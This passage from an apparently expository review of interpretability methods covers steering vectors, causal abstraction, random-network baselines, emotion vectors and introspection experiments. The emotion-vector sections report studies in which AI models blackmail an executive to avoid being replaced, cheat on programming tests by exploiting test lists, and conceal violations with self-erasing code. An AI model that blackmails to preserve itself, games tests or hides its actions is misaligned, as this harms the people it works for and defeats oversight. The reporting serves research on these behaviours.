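Even if much of v lies in the null space, some part of v may still carry the concept. Any vector splits into a part in the null space and a part at right angles to it, and only the second part has a first-order effect on the output. Equivalent vectors differ only by null-space vectors, so they all share that second part. In the example, (1, 0) and (−2, 1) have the same component along w, (0.1, 0.3). The outputs therefore determine the part of v that affects them to first order. The proof rules out only the claim that v as a whole is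 the unique direction for the concept.

The null-space part of v can still mislead a researcher who uses v as a detector, because it contributes to v·h. Researchers should therefore remove that part before testing whether the network uses information along v.

A coarse outcome measure creates a more serious ambiguity. A formality score is a single number, so a small edit changes it by about α(g·v), where g is the score's gradient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, v can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing g·v. Unlike vectors that differ only within the null space, vectors with the same g·v may otherwise affect the text very differently. One might make it more formal by adding legal terms and another by making the sentences longer. Measuring more outcomes can distinguish these vectors, so tests for side effects also help establish what a vector means.

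Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions that could narrow the choice, such as that the true vector has few non-zero entries or that the traits vary independently. Another option is to compare vectors from several settings. A formality vector made from academic text may include technical jargon, while one made from business text may include a professional tone. The component they share is a better candidate for formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and have not compared how well they work in practice.

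### A mapping that does the network's work

Claims about whole algorithms face a similar problem. DAS rotates the activations so that a proposed variable lies along a few coordinates, swaps those coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if any invertible function φ can replace the rotation. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

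- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as pieces of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, if we ignore rounding.

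Carrying in addition shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a network adds 17 and 25 without ever computing a carry. Its activations still determine which numbers it received, so φ can compute the carry and place it in a separate coordinate. The experimenter then swaps in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, so the network should answer 32. Some activation produces that answer, so the inverse of φ can supply it. The network passes the test even though the carry was computed by φ and not by the network.

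Sutter and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to detect when two pairs of inputs are both matching or both mismatched, the same rule as in the four-shapes puzzle. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, suggesting that the intermediate results were available mainly in the earlier layers. With flexible mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, which no longer supported that conclusion. The most flexible mappings also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

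The language-model results were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the John-and-Mary task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the random models don't meet the fifth condition. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

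The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable mapping or that the mapping will work on new data. One algorithm for the equality task stayed at around 50% accuracy even with flexible mappings. For that algorithm, a mapping could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but not 1.28 million, which suggests that it was memorising the 1,000.

Testing on new names separated the trained and untrained language models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, flexible mappings failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where rotations also did reasonably well.

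Restricting the mapping to simple functions limits how much of the computation it can do itself, so its success depends more on the network. A rotation, for example, can find a value only if the network stores it along some set of directions. But the restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information, and a search limited to rotations will miss values stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity. They suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the mapping's complexity.

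Requiring linearity does not fully prevent misleading results. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task too. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear, and DAS found a similar one when that layer had random weights.

### Dead salmon in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect to find.

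*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which a method finds a plausible explanation in a network with no relevant mechanism, usually because its weights are random. It reports that Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in untrained transformers, and that Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

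The paper proposes a test of the null hypothesis that a random network would do just as well. The researcher runs the complete analysis on the trained network and again on B random networks, then counts the number k of random networks that score at least as high:

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.01.

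The paper applied the test to probes, not to interventions. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. For probes that predict the locations of places, the paper kept Pythia-160M's trained word vectors and randomised the later layers. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and probes on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers explained more, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

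The comparison with a random network measures what training has added. Failing this test does not mean that the information is absent, because a random network still passes on much of what its input words contain, including whether a review uses words like "awful".

### Several circuits that pass one test

Comparisons with random networks help expose explanations that fit too easily, but several explanations can also fit a network that does have a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with an OR circuit. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. The last two columns below come from a further test, in which the researcher sets one component to 1 while the input is 0.

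| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the ordinary test. The two smallest are mirror images of each other, so a general preference for simplicity can't choose between them. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of the further test. This test is a swap, because setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have on another input. Swaps can therefore distinguish circuits that ablation can't, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which swaps will be informative.

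The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. It also separates the measured effect of an edit from conclusions about where the mechanism is. The average effect of a fully specified edit on a fully specified set of prompts has one value, but that value doesn't show that the edited component is the only site of the mechanism, because another component may be enough by itself.

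Measurements also need error margins. Researchers usually report interchange accuracy as a single number, although it depends on which pairs they sampled and often on where the search for a mapping started. If a swap works on 85 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, which accounts only for the choice of pairs. Repeating the search from different starting points would show how much the mapping varies. Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes extending the practice to other methods.

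### Which intervention claims survive

If an edit changes a network's output, that result holds regardless of what happens in a random network. But edits also change the outputs of random networks, so the change isn't evidence that the network has learned a concept.

Comparison with random networks rules out some of the evidence that a trained network implements an algorithm. A flexible mapping's perfect score on familiar names doesn't show this, because random Pythia models achieve it too. The claim that GPT-2's MLP holds the position signal also fails. The mapping's score on new names is still evidence, as are the results from rotations, which fit the trained model much better than the random one.

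For steering, a fully random network is too easy to beat because it writes no coherent text and so has no formality or honesty to steer. A better baseline keeps the trained model and scrambles the concept. Raj did this by shuffling the positive and negative answers before averaging. Researchers could also randomise only one block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model.

Beating one of these baselines rules out only that baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two rival algorithms can both have high interchange accuracy. To choose between them, a researcher has to find swaps for which they predict different answers.

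## Combining what activates a direction with what it changes

Recording a network's activations on ordinary inputs can rule out explanations that editing them cannot. Many researchers therefore test both whether a direction is active on inputs that fit its label and whether adding it changes the output to match the label. The birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B passed only the first test, and the steering directions from LoRA and ReFT mostly passed only the second.

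A wrong label is unlikely to pass both tests if the tests are independent. If one wrong label in 20 would pass a test on inputs by chance, and one in 20 would pass a test on outputs, only one in 400 would pass both. But a single confound can explain both results. Suppose a direction that tracks exclamation marks is wrongly labeled "excitement". The direction is active on excited text, and adding it produces exclamation marks, which a judge may read as excitement, so the label could pass both tests. Such confounds are probably common, because language models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began.

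A direction can also pass both tests by combining two others, as the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP does. Subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another avoids that mixture, because the dormant part is the same on all ordinary inputs and cancels out. The resulting direction still includes anything else that differs between the two sets.

### How Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors

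In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence on a large scale, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

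For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token of each, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

This procedure doesn't select vectors for their effect on the output, so the steering tests are new evidence. Using the same topics for every emotion also helps, because a vector for "desperate" can't simply represent eviction notices if the calm and proud stories include them too.

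### Testing the vectors on new inputs

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on text unlike the stories. They ran the model on a large collection of documents and conversations, and the passages with the highest values along each vector illustrated that vector's emotion. They also wrote twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog died that morning, and the matching vectors activated.

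A harder test changed only the dose in the prompt "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", so the danger rose with X while the wording stayed the same. Vector activations changed with the dose. In a related prompt, where the user feels great and asks for more of the drug, changing 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the "terrified" vector's activation, but only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context. A detector for frightening words would not explain this result, but the vector could be detecting danger, so the test doesn't show that it represents fear.

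Checks on new inputs also led the researchers to reject or change some labels. They trained a separate probe to identify a character's underlying emotion even when the character did not express it. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the correct emotion out of fifteen 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little discernible emotional content, so the researchers declined to call it a representation of a lasting emotional state.

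Another set of vectors came from dialogues in which a character hides one emotion behind another. The "hidden anger" vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry". Adding these vectors typically made characters deny the emotion, and had little or no effect on how often the model committed blackmail in a later test. Both results fit the new label, "emotion deflection", better than "hidden anger".

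### Activations that predict steering effects

The study compares the two kinds of evidence most directly in its test of the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. They also recorded each vector's activation while the model read about each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

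They then added each of 35 emotion vectors while the model read half of the activities, leaving the other half as controls. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference in the unedited model predicted its steering effect well (r = 0.85).

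This is much better evidence than 35 separate steering effects, because recordings from the unedited model predicted the direction and relative size of each effect. It is weaker evidence for 35 separate labels. An emotion's pleasantness, as rated by a language model, accounted for much of its vector's correlation with preference (r = 0.76). Most of the pattern could therefore come from a single bad-to-good direction that all the vectors share to different degrees.

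The edits were also large, at half the typical length of an activation. When the researchers added the "blissful" direction at this strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and did not mention fraud. The model's preferences may have changed partly because it could no longer identify the activity.

The correlations with preference were similar at all the layers tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones.

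### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. They ran six versions of the prompt fifty times each. On versions that produced more blackmail, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active and the "calm" vector less active.

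The cheating test used programming tasks whose requirements the model could not legitimately meet. In one task, it had to sum lists faster than Python can, and it could either admit failure or write code that exploited a regularity in the test lists. The edits in this table were one-twentieth as long as a typical activation.

| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
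| blackmail | desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| blackmail | calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| cheating on the list task | desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| cheating on the list task | calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across all seven programming tasks, changing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%.

Other emotions served as controls. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it. The reduction was not an improvement, because at 0.1 the model responded so angrily that it revealed the affair to the whole company, which does not count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result.

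The researchers also checked that the vectors did not carry over events from the stories. When they steered the model with them and asked "What just happened?", it still replied that the conversation had just started.

These results show that small changes along the vectors have large and fairly selective effects. They don't establish how much desperation contributes to the 22% of unsteered runs that end in blackmail. Steering changes the activation by the same amount throughout the run, while the natural activation varies from token to token. Subtracting a fixed amount can also lower the activation below its normal range. A closer test would replace the component along the "desperate" vector at each token with its value from a matching scenario without the threat.

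Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They do not claim that it feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They also say the vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories, and that many other factors influence blackmail and cheating.

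### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from emotional stories would capture part of the situational representation. The "desperate" vector would then stand for something like "an agent running out of options", and would pass the same tests on inputs and outputs.

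This is possible because using the same topics for every emotion balances the starting situation of the stories but not the details that the model adds. In one "desperate" story, a man has already lost his job and his wife, and security guards are approaching. In a "calm" story, a cancelled party gives a man time to finish his reports.

Peiris's evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, vectors for negative emotions and for personality traits such as perfectionism made the model less likely to take destructive actions. In another, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model failed at a task and less active when it found a way to cheat. The "satisfied" vector became more active when the model finished a proof that was wrong. Peiris argues that changes in situation explain all these results more simply than emotions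 do.

Some of these arguments are weak. A person can be satisfied with a wrong proof, and fear can make people cautious while desperation makes them reckless. Peiris replies that the emotional account is hard to refute if each emotion can have its own effects, but the same is true of an account in which each situation can have its own effects. In the programming task, steering with "desperate" increased cheating while the text showed no clear sign of desperation, which contradicts Peiris's claim that it changed the model's tone but not its behaviour.

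Peiris's main proposed test uses episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed a violation, for example by writing code that erased itself. Anthropic reported that sparse-autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but did not report how active the emotion vectors were. If the emotion vectors were flat while those features were active, the emotion vectors would not capture something important to the behaviour. A second test would check whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

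The first test would help decide whether emotion vectors can serve as an alarm for bad behaviour, but it would not show what "desperate" represents in the blackmail scenario, because Sofroniew and colleagues already accept that other representations contribute to misbehaviour. That requires cases where the two labels predict different results, as with the colour and the owner of an Othello disc. One could compare a calm character who has run out of options with a desperate character who still has several. If the vector is more active for the desperate character, and steering changes the emotion without changing the model's estimate of how many options are left, the emotional label is better.

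### What open models add

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from two models that anyone can download, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis's correlation with emotional intensity depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

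They did not test whether the vectors affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues had themselves called the geometry unsurprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show it too.

*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, an informal study of Gemma 3 12B, tested how steering along a vector from "calm" to "desperate" affected the model's behaviour. It also tested random directions of equal size for comparison and checked the output's coherence.

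| Edit | Blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| calm | 13% | 100% |
| none | 67% | 100% |
| desperate | 80% | 80% |
| desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the fall to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise to 80% could easily be. The random directions also eliminated blackmail, but they did so by reducing the output to nonsense, which shows why coherence matters. The experiment had no random control at the lower strength, where the result was cleanest.

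The same study found a direction that distinguished runs about to end in blackmail from other runs. Steering along it barely changed the blackmail rate, and removing it from every layer produced gibberish. Yet its cosine similarity with the emotional direction was about 0.75, so steering along either direction also moves activations largely along the other. The researcher steered the two at different layers and on different scales, which might explain the different results, rather than emotion.

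*Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat-trained* reports that, in Gemma-2-2B, a vector for authorization changed cheating as effectively as emotion vectors did. Evidently, vectors labelled as something other than emotion can also influence this kind of behaviour.

### A variable that can be read but does not control choices

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction that passed the test on inputs but failed the test on outputs. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, because they might still recover it, than after a settled one.

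In Gemma 3 4B, researchers subtracted the average activation on prompts about open, "paper" outcomes from the average on matched prompts about settled ones. A direction computed this way from 756 pairs at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples, including some written by another model. The researchers then added the direction at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5.

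The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the push was towards "settled" or "paper", so reversing the vector did not reverse the effect.

The unedited model gave a similar result. Initially, each standard deviation increase in a prompt's value along the direction was associated with a bet about 84 francs larger. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for factors such as the topic and the amount of money, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in activation was almost unrelated to the difference in bet (r = 0.07) or in risk level (r = 0.001). This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on how strong an edit is or where it is made.

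The steering result alone would be less convincing. As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each outcome as "realized" or "paper" while steering it with a closely related direction. Steering one way raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. If an edit hardly changes a direct judgement about the variable, its failure to change a bet is weak evidence that bets don't depend on the variable. The unsteered model also classified only 52% of cases correctly, about as well as guessing. It may encode the difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt without using it to represent whether an outcome is final. Each steering comparison also excluded more than a quarter of the prompts for lack of valid answers.

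### Testing a written description in both directions

A label such as "desperate" is a very short description. Two recent methods produce longer ones and test them against both activations and effects.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the other, which sees only the explanation, tries to reconstruct h. The score is

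1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of h from its mean)

so always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score shows that the explanation carries information about the activation, but not that its statements are true, because the two copies could use particular phrases as a private code. Some explanations contained false details, such as a king who wasn't in the text, although the general theme was usually right.

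To test an explanation's connection to the output, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it". The explanation at the end of the line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words ("carrot" became "cheese"), and used the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector:

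Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

When the steering was strong enough, the next line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked only about half the time. The test links the wording of the explanation to a predicted change in the poem. The test is not decisive, because the second copy is a language model reading a text about mice, and its output might promote "mouse" even if the original explanation was wrong about the plan.

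At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model wrote new text from the description, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
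- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.

The first test is fairly easy to pass because random text seldom contains the concept. The description "American places" might pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The second test shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but the description can miss other things that drive it. The third is the most informative because the simulated values have to be accurate enough for later layers to use. But it tests when the neuron fires more than how its firing affects those layers, since two descriptions that predict the same activations would repair the damage equally well.

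### Words the model could say

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, July 2026) studies representations that it compares to a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness for information that many mental processes can share. It likens these representations to thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning, unlike the automatic processing that keeps them balanced.

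The method starts from the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would already predict from that layer. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* explains that this can go wrong because an earlier layer may not represent things in the form that the last step takes as input. Anthropic's Jacobian lens corrects for this by first multiplying the activation by a table of sensitivities. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, distinguishes this lens from the "J-space", the set of representations that the lens picks out.

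The researchers first looked for representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace. Editing the directions the lens finds changes what the model reports, but this is unsurprising because the lens selects them for their connection to words. Effects on other tasks are better evidence of a workspace.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an edit that disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason flexibly with that fact, but left its automatic processing of the language intact. The intact processing is evidence against general damage and suggests that the model holds the fact in at least two forms. However, explicit report might be easier to disrupt than automatic processing. Ruling that out would require a double dissociation, in which a second edit disrupts the processing but not the report.

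Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings in an open model, as reported in the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and Hugging Face reproduced a small example. The attempt on GPT-2 failed. That model is much older and smaller than current ones, so it may lack such representations, or the lens may not find them there.

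## Asking a model whether its activations were changed

Suppose a researcher adds a vector for "bread" to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The model replies that it detects a thought about bread. The reply is true, and the model would have replied differently without the vector. But the vector may have made "yes" a more likely answer to any question, and it also makes the word "bread" more likely. Together, these two effects would produce the same reply in a model that couldn't detect changes to its activations.

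### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this procedure, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey made a vector by recording the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average over other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey added a vector at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply.

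Another model judged the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a steered model might start writing about bread and then infer from that text that its activations had been changed.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When nothing was injected, the publicly released models reported detecting a thought in none of 100 trials, so their true false-positive rate is probably below about 3%. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and the model then detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

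Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report on its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The state must affect the report through the network's activations, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own. A model whose activations were changed to make it more likely to say "love" might start a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finish it with "love" without representing anything about itself.

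The yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence for the fourth condition, which Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly. It counts as evidence because adding a vector for bread would not obviously make the model more likely to say "yes". But it could, if claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way for the model to start talking about bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

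A correct reply can support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects a change | injection raises "yes" on this question more than on comparable questions | a general push towards "yes" |
| The model can name the content | its guesses follow the injected concept even when the vector isn't promoting the word | the vector promotes its own word |
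| The model has access to its own states | the report draws on something absent from the text, and the model can tell an altered state from an altered input | a general alarm for anything unusual |

### Does injection make "yes" more likely to any question?

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the models did not say "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online study of 14 open models, argues that this control can miss a general push toward "yes". If "yes" starts out extremely unlikely, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", even a large shift in the logits barely changes its probability, so counting answers will not reveal the shift.

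The study therefore compared logit differences. Averaged over the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the detection question towards "yes" by only 0.013 more than it shifted answers to factual questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the extra shift varied widely between models. It was +4.14 in one small Qwen model and −2.83 in a larger one.

The same study proposes that injection mostly makes a model less sure of its answers. Confident "no" answers moved towards "yes", and in several models confident "yes" answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" moved towards "no". Lost confidence probably explains part of the effect, but it can't easily explain all of it, because a model that has lost all confidence should say "yes" only about half the time, and some of the detection rates below are higher than that. In Lindsey's published examples, the model also always picked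 its most likely next token, so lost confidence alone should not have changed "no" to "yes", though Lindsey selected those examples.

In one small model, a general push toward "yes" explains all the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its answers seemed to detect the strongest injection at the first layer 97.3% of the time. That injection raised the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 3.19. It raised the difference by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical (r = 0.999). The apparent accuracy also depends on the correction. The difference started at −3.96, so the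 model still preferred "no" on average even after the strongest injection.

Factual questions are an imperfect control because they differ from the detection question in many ways. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used closer controls. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and asked some questions that kept the talk of injected thoughts but should be answered "no". These included whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, whether a different model had received an injection, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

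At many layers, the injected model answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which Lederman and Mahowald attribute to a bias towards "yes" that this kind of prompt brings out. At other layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself. In Qwen, injections at layer 30 led the model to report a thought in 53.9% of coherent replies, averaged over strengths. At the highest strength there, it answered that it felt it had hands 29% of the time and agreed with the story about the cow 16.3% of the time. Rates this high mean that some of the apparent detection is a general tendency to agree with strange claims. But no control question at these layers got as many yeses as the real one.

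### Locating the altered sentence

A question whose answer isn't yes or no avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into the tokens of one, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They repeated this for each of the ten positions, so neither the wording of the sentences nor a preference for certain numbers could produce a high score. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

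So the model that completely failed the yes-or-no test does carry usable information about an injection's location and strength. It could use this information only when the injection was at an early layer. Accuracy fell to chance for injections after layer 8 when the model had to locate the sentence, and after layer 10 when it had to compare strengths.

Asking a model to locate a change raises a problem similar to the yes-bias. An injection might make a sentence stand out, so that the model would give that sentence's number in answer to almost any question beginning "Which sentence". Researchers could test for this by keeping the same injection and asking which sentence is the shortest. The dependence on early layers is also a reason for caution. The first layers work with something close to the words themselves, so adding a vector there resembles changing the text, and a model can notice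 odd text without any access to its own states.

### Ending the injection before the question

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector is still active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They stopped injecting the concept before they asked the model about the injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the activations the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

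When the researchers asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The controls gave mixed results. Over 16 versions of the prompt, random vectors of equal length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. Injection changed answers to easy factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence because the same shift in logits barely changes a probability near zero. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to a shift of about 4.4 in the logit difference, which would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%. Questions that confuse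 the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control, and the answers to these moved by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they moved more than the answer to the question about injection did, though not with the explanatory document.

The results with other prompts don't fit the explanation that the model learned from the document where to look. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on trials with and without an injection. Guessing would score 50%.

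| What the prompt said | Added text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| researchers inject concepts into activations (true) | none | 50% |
| researchers inject concepts into activations (true) | explanatory document | 70% |
| researchers fine-tuned the weights (false) | explanatory document | 84% |
| researchers made a concept "more salient" in some way | none | 68% |
| researchers made a concept "more salient" in some way | meaningless filler | 84% |

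A false account of the experiment worked better than the true one, and filler text helped as much as any explanation. The vague prompt asks whether a concept seems salient. A model could answer that from the concept's influence on its processing, without recognising that anyone had interfered. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because the model said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection.

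Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to read the model's provisional answer at each layer. After an injection, "yes" approached 100% in layers 58 to 62 of the 64, but fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same late suppression in their two larger models, even on trials where the model's final answer reported no detection. Counting only final answers may therefore underestimate how much of the disturbance models detect.

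### Noticing something without knowing what

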